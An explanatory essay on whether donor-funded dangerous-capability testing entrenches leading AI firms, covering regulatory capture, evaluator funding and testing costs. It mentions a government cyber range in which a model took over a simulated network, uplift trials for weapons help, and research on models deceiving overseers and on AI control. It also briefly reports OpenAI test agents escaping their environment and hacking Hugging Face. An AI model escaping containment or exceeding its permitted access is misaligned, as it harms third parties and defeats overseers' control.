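# Whether investor-funded dangerous-capability evaluation regimes entrench incumbent AI firms

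## The argument and what it has to show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could give serious help with large-scale harm, such as a biological or cyber attack, or cause such harm itself. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, run these tests on their own systems, often before release. Government institutes and independent organisations also test the models. Some funding for the independent work comes from donors who also own shares in AI companies. Critics argue that the policies these donors support, chiefly testing before release and voluntary safety commitments by companies, help the leading firms and leave stricter remedies unused. That argument combines separate claims about money, markets and motives, which people who make it often conflate.

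### How the tests work

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to test how far a model could get in a cyberattack. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, which AISI estimates would take humans 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. By May 2026, AISI reported, a newer version of the same model was finishing in 6 of 10 attempts, so the estimate of the danger had risen without a new product launch. The exercise is easier than many real attacks because the simulated networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts with some access.

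Biological tests often compare groups of people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets out the design that company safety policies imply for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers recruit non-experts, give only some of them access to the model, and ask everyone to plan an attack. Specialists then grade the plans. The difference between the groups' grades is the "uplift", which counts only if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter. The developer sets a danger threshold in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's threshold for biology, which a model crosses if it enables someone with only introductory experience in the subject to develop a biological weapon.

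After seeing the result, a developer can release the model unchanged, release it with safeguards, or hold it back. Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to selected users. In June 2026 it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Fable 5 routes certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers gets a version with some safeguards lifted. Under a voluntary framework, a testing or safety commitment that the law does not require, the developer chooses among these options.

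### Testing and its alternatives

Capability testing policy includes both laws that require evaluations and voluntary commitments to run them. Most of the harms it addresses have not happened yet.

Liability applies after someone is harmed. The injured person sues, and a court decides whether the developer must pay. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general rules such as tort law can govern AI without changes. He also argues that statutes written for a particular technology tend to entrench incumbents.

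A present-harms audit examines a deployed system for harms already occurring, such as discrimination, error or loss of privacy. Since 2023, New York City has required bias audits of AI tools used in employment decisions. Structural remedies change the market itself, through measures such as breaking up companies, limiting partnerships between them, requiring their products to work with rivals' products, and building public computing capacity.

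A legislature could adopt all four instruments at once. The critics' complaint is about which one gets the money and the attention.

### The four premises

An investor-donor is a person or fund that owns shares in AI companies and also pays for AI safety research, evaluation or policy work. The full argument against investor-donors has four premises:

1. Donors with large AI holdings pay for much of the evaluation of frontier models and the policy work around it.
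2. That work favours capability testing and voluntary frameworks over liability, present-harms audits and structural remedies.
3. Such testing leaves large developers better placed than the alternatives would.
4. The donors' holdings help to explain why the work they fund favours testing.

Entrenchment is a lasting gain in an incumbent's position relative to its position under a stated alternative policy. To show entrenchment, a critic needs only premises 1 to 3 and the assumption that the funded work has some effect on the rules. If testing gives large developers an edge, they keep it whether the donors acted from greed or from an honest fear of engineered pandemics. To show self-interest, the critic also needs premise 4. Premise 4 can be true even if premise 3 is false, since a donor might hope for a commercial advantage that testing fails to deliver.

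Premise 1 concerns shareholdings and grants, which a 2023 Politico investigation brought to wide notice. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for detecting AI systems that escape human control, shows why the shares might matter. It recommends philanthropy as the main source of funds because donors fully independent of the monitored companies avoid a structural dependency. A donor who invests in those companies is not fully independent. But the proposal also warns that AI safety philanthropists hold particular assumptions about the nature and timing of AI risk, which could shape what a monitor looks for. Those assumptions could lead even a funder with no shares to the preferences in premise 2.

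Funders other than investors also neglect audits. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) estimates that dedicated funding for AI in development contexts is 350 to 600 million dollars a year, concentrated in roughly a dozen institutions, and identifies none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its grants. Public funding has a related gap, since less than a third of the European Union's AI-related research calls over two decades mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics. A funder with no portfolio to protect can evidently neglect this kind of scrutiny, so premise 4 does not follow from premise 2.

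Direct evidence of motive is scarcer. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that leaders and investors at OpenAI who have interests in bioscience may gain when safety policy centres on weapons risks, because that approach treats dangerous knowledge as a risk to manage without vetoing access to it. The paper presents this as a hypothesis that overlapping investment networks make more plausible but do not prove. The hypothesis concerns company insiders and does not directly address the people who pay outside evaluators.

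### Regulatory capture

Premise 3 draws on an older idea from economics, regulatory capture, in which public rules are steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Most accounts begin with Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase there. Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit.

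Stigler argued that a powerful industry would prefer rules that keep out new entrants to a cash subsidy, which new entrants would share. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also ran a statistical test on the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. Limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where long rail hauls made trucks less of a threat to the railroads. They were also looser where the roads were better, so the limits reflected a public purpose as well as private interests.

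Government policy has also sometimes favoured smaller firms. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received a quota equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent, much as thresholds in AI laws now spare smaller developers.

Dal Bó (2006), in the review *Regulatory Capture*, defines capture broadly as the process by which special interests affect any form of state intervention, and narrowly as the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. An investor's funding of a think tank's work on testing could count as capture in the broad sense, but hardly in the narrow one.

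The broad sense, though, includes much ordinary lobbying. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), therefore count a case as capture only if industry influence produced a policy outcome against the public interest. By that standard, a rule can entrench incumbents without being capture. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established firms bear the cost far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the market. Both policies may still be worth having despite these effects.

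Scholars of capture have grown more careful about alleging it. Wallach, reviewing Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's edited volume, reports their complaint that most people who allege capture never establish a well-specified causal claim. Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree and find that the older, more extreme diagnoses no longer have compelling evidence.

AI may nonetheless be unusually open to regulatory capture, as Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, a 2025 article in *AI & Society*. His reasons, as Dickinson summarises them, are rapid innovation, the gap in knowledge between industry and regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. In Dickinson's account, agencies struggle to hire people who understand current systems, and even the experts they do hire lack inside knowledge of how companies use them. Officials therefore turn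 to the dominant companies, which can present their internal procedures as "best practices", knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to comply.

Much of this applies to every policy instrument. A judge in a liability case or an official in an antitrust agency faces the same gap in knowledge. The gap may matter more for testing, because someone has to decide what counts as a dangerous result, and the developers know their models best.

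### Bootleggers and Baptists

None of this requires bad faith. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle recalled that when he reviewed proposed regulations as a government economist, he was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared losing costly rules. He named his explanation after two groups that support Sunday closing laws. Baptists lobby for these laws out of conviction, while bootleggers support them because bars and liquor stores close for the day. Regulators are also content because the laws are easy to administer. Yandle also cited the London weavers of the thirteenth century, who obtained a provision in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the realm to match the London dimensions.

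The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and incumbent developers as the bootleggers. It grants that many of the advocates are undoubtedly sincere. Investor-donors fit neither role neatly, because the same person can truly fear what AI might do and also get richer if the leading companies prosper. Yandle's theory explains how premises 1 to 3 could all hold even if every donor acts honestly, and for the same reason it cannot establish premise 4.

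### Exclusion and shielding

An incumbent can gain from regulation in two ways. Exclusion makes it harder for rivals to enter the market or grow. Shielding spares the incumbent something it would like less, such as a stricter rule, a lawsuit or a break-up. A strict, mandatory testing law might exclude rivals by imposing costs that a start-up cannot afford. A weak voluntary framework excludes hardly any rivals, since they are free to ignore it, but it may shield the incumbent if legislators accept it in place of binding law.

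A test could exclude competitors or shield developers, but evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other and often counts against it. A more demanding test makes exclusion more plausible and is harder to describe as lenient, although even a strict test could shield a developer if passing it became a defence in court.

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy specialists, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would leave regulation too weak or prevent it altogether, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of the three thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant in a business of "billion-dollar training runs". Another said developers were not seeking such barriers because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully, a reason that no longer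 applies. A former congressional staffer described a mixed case, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law, so that it spends no more on compliance while its competitors have to rise to the same level. These are informed fears from a small sample, and they don't measure what happened in the market.

Whether a testing regime entrenches incumbents also depends on the policy it is compared with. A mandatory test adds a cost and may slow entrants compared with no regulation. The same test might leave entrants better off than strict liability would, because one liability judgment could bankrupt a small developer but do little harm to a large one. Almost any testing regime would look favorable to the largest firms compared with breaking them up.

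Critics use different baselines. Dickinson judges new technology rules against the common law. The R Street Institute prefers private governance by insurers, standard-setting bodies and the industry itself, partly because it expects public rules to raise rivals' costs. Its remedy for exclusion therefore looks much like the self-regulation that other critics regard as shielding.

### Who makes the argument

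Researchers who study AI's present harms object mainly to what testing leaves out. Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, warns in *The Siren Song of AI Safety* that work done in the name of "AI safety" risks building a technical bureaucracy that supports the industry's endless demand for data. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the AI accountability research group AIAL, identifies 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles published around the EU AI Act negotiations and three global AI summits. These cases document influence, but they don't show what the rules would have been without it.

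Antimonopoly groups want structural remedies, and some academics would go further. *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) calls for democratic control over technological infrastructure. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, a column in The New Republic, Noah (2026) accepts that AI needs regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

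Advocates of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, fear rules that only a company with central control over its model could satisfy. Venture investors with AI holdings have also warned about regulation. One of them, Andreessen Horowitz, announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates opposed to "misguided regulatory policy". Wei and colleagues list the firm among companies whose accusations of regulatory capture seem self-serving. They also caution against declaring AI policy already captured, and most of their interviewees did not think it was. If owning AI shares is a reason to distrust a donor who supports testing, it is also a reason to distrust a venture investor who opposes it.

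## Who owns AI shares and who pays the evaluators

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested. All three also fund AI safety work, so the critics' first premise, about who funds evaluation, has a factual basis. Some of the shares have since changed hands, however, and Anthropic's founders and staff have become potential donors on a far larger scale.

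### The shareholders

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes at length from the November 2026 New York Times article that reported the transfer. The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. The couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, would not name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept the shares or where the proceeds would go. Moskovitz and Tuna were plainly investor-donors until the transfer, but the term now fits the nonprofit better if it still holds the shares and pays for safety work.

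Moskovitz, once a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board, has also distanced himself somewhat from the company. He told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

Tallinn gives to safety organisations directly and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, puts the fund's grants since 2019 at $150 million. Schmidt gives through Schmidt Sciences, a research funder he founded with his wife, Wendy.

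FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, invested far more than any of them, putting $500 million into Anthropic after the first round. Bankman-Fried was also backing work on AI risk at the time. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its stake was sold in 2024 for $884 million, which went towards repaying customers (Fortune, 2025). *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the collapse took about $32 million a year out of AI safety grants. Fraud caused that loss, not AI share prices, but people in the field still cite it as a warning about relying on one donor.

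Anthropic's seven founders, who hold about 240 million shares each (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. By one calculation, the pledge was worth about $79 billion in late October 2026 at the last private price (Sataua 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). In November the company listed at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, which raised the pledge's value to $112 billion (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable and leaves the timing and recipients open, so nothing commits the founders to fund AI safety, including evaluation.

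Giving the shares away would not end the founders' control either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, held jointly by the founders, that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters but no right to profits. A founder who keeps just 2 per cent of the ordinary shares he or she had at the listing still has a say in how to vote the special share, as Sataua explains. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can appoint a majority of the board.

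Anthropic's 5,300 employees may become important donors sooner than the founders. The company encourages them to donate equity by matching their gifts with nonvoting shares. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, Pollard reports, so most of this money has not yet reached recipients.

The OpenAI Foundation's endowment is a stake of roughly a quarter in OpenAI, and its board is almost identical to the company's. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. SecureBio, a nonprofit whose AI team works on biological risks from AI, has taken the foundation's money for a separate project on detecting pathogens. A SecureBio employee has asked publicly whether the AI team might soften its criticism of OpenAI to protect that income. To guard against this, SecureBio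 gives the AI and detection teams separate leaders and budgets.

### Coefficient Giving

Most of the philanthropic money in this argument passes through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune supplies most of what it gives away. Pollard puts its total giving since 2014 at more than $8 billion, a figure that covers global health and animal welfare as well as AI. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the organisation was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. About half of that goes to global health charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

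Estimates of Coefficient's share of AI safety funding depend on what they count. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates 30 to 40 per cent by dividing about $336 million in Coefficient grants since 2017 by all tracked funding from any source. The essay does not itemise the tracked funding. It also gives $336 million as Coefficient's total giving to all causes since 2011, which cannot be right because Coefficient has given away billions. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and philanthropy, put the share at more than half in early 2025, but he counted only philanthropic money. Neither estimate separates Coefficient's funding for evaluations from its funding for other AI safety work.

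### The Politico investigation

Politico's 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* traced some of this money to Washington, focusing on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. Fellows went to the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to the majority leader's work on AI legislation. Another fellow, who came to Congress straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing regime for advanced AI. Current and former fellows also worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

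The grants to think tanks were larger. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. The RAND Corporation received $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI, and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. That September he became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

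In the month of the first RAND grant, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing AI developers to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder set up. He wrote that he had already shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet.

Politico also described Open Philanthropy's close personal ties to Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been the roommate of her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, and Open Philanthropy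 gave OpenAI a $30 million grant the next year.

Most of the organisations replied. Levine, then speaking for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows. He described the OpenAI money as a grant for safety work that bought no equity, and said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no particular policy goals and did not select for belief in long-term AI risk. But in a document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said they need not share any particular worldview.

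RAND said its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions, and that Alstott had wanted to keep his plan private because it was unfinished. CSET said it had complete discretion over its research. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not draft legislation on subjects where their backers might gain.

Nobody Politico quoted disputed the grants or the personal ties. The financial interest was harder to find in 2023 than it would be now. Moskovitz was worth nearly $19 billion, so even funding all of Anthropic's 2021 round would have cost him less than 1 per cent of his fortune. The stake became worth billions only later, when he was giving it away or had already done so.

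### What the evaluators accept

An evaluator can take money from the developer whose models it tests, from people who have invested in that developer, or from employees who donate their shares. Evaluators differ widely in which of these sources they accept.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their systems, refuses money from AI companies and says it has never accepted any. It does make heavy use of free access to their models, which is valuable and which the companies can withdraw. METR also turns down donations that frontier companies' employees make or direct, a rule that its *Why donate?* repeats for prospective donors. In an earlier post, METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that it was then open to gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. By tightening the rule, METR has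 given up a source of income that Anthropic's listing could have made very large.

METR takes money from AI investors. Its donor list includes Schmidt Sciences and grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended. *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*, a page in the unofficial database Longterm Wiki, lists one of those grants, from 2025, as $548,000 including matching funds and gives Jaan Tallinn as the source. METR's many other supporters include the Audacious Project (a TED funding programme that gave METR its first large grant), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AISI. The European Union's AI Office also pays it a small amount for technical help. METR does not publish amounts for these donors, so it could still rely heavily on one or two of them.

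Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them, charges the developers. It started with a grant from Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*) and in January 2026 became a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in more established industries. Apollo charges the market rate, accepts no payment that depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from the companies it tests. Even so, a developer that dislikes a report can hire a different evaluator next time, and has more reason to do so than a donor with no stake in the result.

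Epoch AI, a research institute that builds benchmarks and evaluates models, accepts money from both developers and investors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants from Coefficient since June 2022, totaling about $47.8 million. Nearly half of that came from a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have added about $1.2 million. Epoch has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and says it charges its partners at least what an industry consultant would. It keeps part of its own money in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that the gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. Epoch does not lobby or recommend policies, so its grants show more about who funds measurement than about who funds advocacy.

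According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI, which rates companies on their safety practices, gets most of its funding from Tallinn, has an Anthropic researcher advising on its rating method, and publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. Anthropic has consistently come first in its ratings. SaferAI has also repeatedly cut Anthropic's score, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which makes it less likely that the ratings are meant to please an investor. Anthropic may rank first because of favouritism or because its practices are better than those of the other companies, and the funding alone cannot show which.

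Redwood Research, which develops methods for controlling AI systems that might work against their users, gives critics a clear example of one funder keeping a safety organisation going with a single grant. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports from Redwood's tax filings that its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. In November 2025, Coefficient awarded it $36,566,000.

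Yet Redwood fits premise 1 less well than it seems to, because Moskovitz and Tuna had already transferred their Anthropic shares when Coefficient made that grant. The fortune behind Coefficient came from Facebook and may still include shares in its parent, Meta, which also develops AI models. But a grant from former Anthropic shareholders is weaker evidence for the critics than a grant from Tallinn or from a foundation that depends on OpenAI stock.

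### Marriages and job moves

Some of the ties Politico found have ended. Matheny left the Long-Term Benefit Trust at the end of 2023, and Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in 2024. But Karnofsky has moved closer to the company, joining its technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job has affected Coefficient's grants, but objects that nothing guarantees it can't. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, acknowledged in its public summary of its conflict of interest rules that many of its staff had close personal ties to organisations that benefited from its grants.

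The evaluators faced similar questions after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, TNW reports. METR now lists Greenblatt among its technical staff.

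Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* for Axios, reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies, while several groups are competing to become the trusted outside testers.

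METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. That timing is a defense against a charge that his board seat influenced the investigation, but it does not resolve concerns about METR's next review of OpenAI. Nor does a ban on company money remove a conflict of interest created by a marriage. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at the labs are well suited to testing their models. This is a fair description of the hiring problem, but it also means that an evaluator could refuse all money from AI investors and still send a developer's former colleagues to inspect it.

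### A grant budget that follows the share price

When Politico asked Moskovitz about his Anthropic shares in 2023, he promised that any returns would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". The later transfer to a nonprofit went further, because he gave up the shares before any sale. If he and Tuna cannot profit from the stake, critics can no longer say that they support testing to make themselves richer.

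When a lab's share price falls, a fund that owns its shares has less to give in grants, and the loss depends heavily on the size of the holding. A hypothetical fund with $10 billion, 40 per cent of it in one lab's shares, would lose $2 billion, or 20 per cent of its assets, if those shares halved in value and nothing else changed. If it pays out a tenth of its assets each year, it would have to cut its grants from $1 billion to $800 million. A fund with 5 per cent of its money in the lab would lose 2.5 per cent of its assets. These figures are the same whether the fund belongs to a billionaire or to a charity.

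So Moskovitz's reply answers the concern about private gain, but the grant budget still depends on the share price for as long as the nonprofit keeps the stock. Someone running such a fund could unselfishly want the lab to prosper, because a higher share price would pay for more vaccines or safety research. Selling the shares and buying a broad mix of other assets would remove most of that dependence. The dependence alone doesn't show that anyone has let it affect a grant or a policy position.

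Tallinn has defended his approach, which he describes as roughly investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. In an online exchange with critics, he argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic without him. He also argues that his giving rises with his wealth, and that the world needs it most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do well. Epoch gives much the same reason for owning AI stocks.

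Tallinn accepted that his critics had a point if one judges the policy as though everyone in his position would follow it. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, had said he turned down the chance to invest in Anthropic to avoid signalling approval of its plans and becoming biased in its favour. Tallinn said the worry about signalling had made him hesitate too. He also admitted that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the money may arrive too late if AI advances very fast.

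His argument about timing works as a kind of insurance, and how well it works depends on why AI shares fall. If they fall because AI progress has slowed, evaluators may have less danger to look for. But if they fall because a lab has had a serious accident, or because a price war has pushed companies to cut corners, evaluators would lose funding just when they had more to do. TNW emphasizes this second possibility, warning that a fall in AI shares would shrink the AI auditing budget as the case for auditing grew stronger.

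Berger defends the use of philanthropic money for this work. He told Smith that Redwood and similar organisations "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", because government institutes have struggled to keep staff and companies should not regulate themselves. When Smith raised the impression that Coefficient was becoming the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger rejected the label and said Coefficient lacked the personal stakes that others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. In July he had said he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" as new donors arrived. These replies do not fully answer the concern TNW raised, which would remain even with ten foundations sharing the work if they all held shares in the same two companies.

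Coefficient's money has come mostly from a Facebook fortune, so the dependence on Anthropic and OpenAI shares is still mostly a future possibility. Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, has estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to about $37 billion. Berger described a similar annual sum as equal to four or five Gates Foundations, but less than a tenth of all American giving. In Ransohoff's model, the annual figure approaches $100 billion if valuations double and donors give faster.

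*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the question of what happens if an AI company's employees become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee that company. METR's ban on staff donations addresses direct gifts, but it may not cover money that employees give to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR, and METR does accept grants from pooled funds. The employees' gifts should be more secure than FTX's were. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports the view that, unlike FTX-funded grants, donations of honestly earned shares could not be clawed back, even if the AI industry collapsed. Recipients would keep what they had already received but would need other funding for the following year's budget.

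## How a testing requirement changes the cost of competing

A testing requirement raises the amount a developer must spend before it can sell a model, regardless of who pays the evaluators. Incumbents benefit if the extra cost keeps smaller rivals out. How many rivals it keeps out depends mainly on the cost of a test relative to the cost of the model.

### The decision to enter

Suppose a developer must spend T to train a model and F to test it, and expects the model to earn R after running costs. A testing rule raises the R the developer needs to enter the market from more than T to more than T + F. The rule therefore keeps out developers whose expected earnings fall between T and T + F.

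Suppose, hypothetically, that a required test costs $5 million. For a developer that spends $200 million on training, the test adds 2.5 per cent to the cost. That developer would drop out if it expected revenue of $203 million, but go ahead if it expected $210 million. For a developer that spends $5 million on training, the same test doubles the cost, and a project with expected revenue of $9 million goes from a profit to a loss. The effect on competition therefore depends heavily on whether a rule covers developers of cheap models. California's frontier AI law, for instance, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and singles out developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

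Developers with more users have an advantage even over competitors that can afford the test. To recover $5 million, a company with a billion users needs to earn an extra half a cent from each, while a company with a million users needs an extra $5 from each.

Testing can also delay a release. Suppose a new model would earn $300 million over the next year, before a better one replaces it. Each month of waiting for test results then costs the developer $25 million, five times the price of the test. An incumbent can keep selling its previous model while it waits. If that model still brings in $15 million a month, the incumbent loses only $10 million a month, while an entrant with nothing else to sell loses the full $25 million. Developers can shorten the wait by testing early versions during training, so a rule that allows this harms entrants less than one that lets testing begin only after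 training ends.

### What testing costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's proposed rules for general-purpose models, the strictest version then under negotiation. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, assumed that a developer would assign five extra staff to internal evaluation for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries. The developer would also pay for an external evaluation, write technical documentation and run a quality management system. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the estimates were €362,500 for internal evaluation, €101,162 for external evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

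| Training compute (operations) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Compliance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The largest model in the table requires 33 times the investment of the smallest, but less than twice the compliance cost. Compliance is a small share of investment for every model, but that share is about 19 times larger for the smallest model than for the largest.

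The percentages are low in large part because The Future Society assigns every model the same €41 million for a year's staff, based on OpenAI's 2022 payroll. A start-up would spend far less. If one counts only chips, other hardware and energy, the smallest model costs about €19 million and the compliance share rises to roughly 4 per cent. The price of external evaluation is also a guess about a future market, since academics and nonprofits were doing the work at the time. An uplift trial could well cost more than €101,162.

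The Future Society used its low cost estimates to argue for stricter rules, but it made some cautious assumptions, such as allowing for a second external evaluation after a developer fails the first. Even if the true costs were several times higher, they would still be a small burden for the largest companies. A $2.9 million test, which would cost as much as Redwood Research spent in all of 2024, would add about 0.3 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run.

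American estimates cover reporting, which is cheaper still. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reviews a Commerce Department proposal that would have required quarterly reports from companies with the largest models and computing clusters. The department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if all 15 had to report. Industry groups objected that this was far too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. That is a weak method, but even 1,140 hours of a lawyer's time would cost only about $115,000 at the wage California's economists used.

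Rinehart also describes California's new rules on automated decisions in areas such as lending, housing and employment. The state's economists expected them to cost each business between $21,874 and $32,810 in the first year. That is a small sum for an AI company, but in the broadest scenario the rules reach 52,326 businesses, most of which have no training budget. Small firms may also pay more for the same work because they have to hire outsiders. The state estimated that a privacy risk assessment would cost $6,768, but at the consultants' rates Rinehart quotes, it would cost $17,760.

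Training costs vary far more than testing costs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses estimates from Epoch AI's database, which put training costs at $50,000 for GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is much lower than The Future Society's because it covers the training run, while The Future Society counts the purchase of the chips and a year of salaries. Dario Amodei has said that Claude 3 cost between $30 million and $300 million. He predicted that the frontier models of 2024 would cost about $1 billion, and that later ones would cost $10 billion if the trend continued.

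The $5 million test in the example would have cost 100 times as much as training GPT-2 and more than twice as much as training GPT-3. It would have added 12 per cent to the cost of GPT-4 and would add half a per cent to the cost of a $1 billion model. The difficult cases are in the middle. The European Commission estimates that training a model at the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of euros. If training cost €50 million, a €5 million test would add 10 per cent, a noticeable expense but one that a well-funded start-up could probably afford.

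### A market that concentrates anyway

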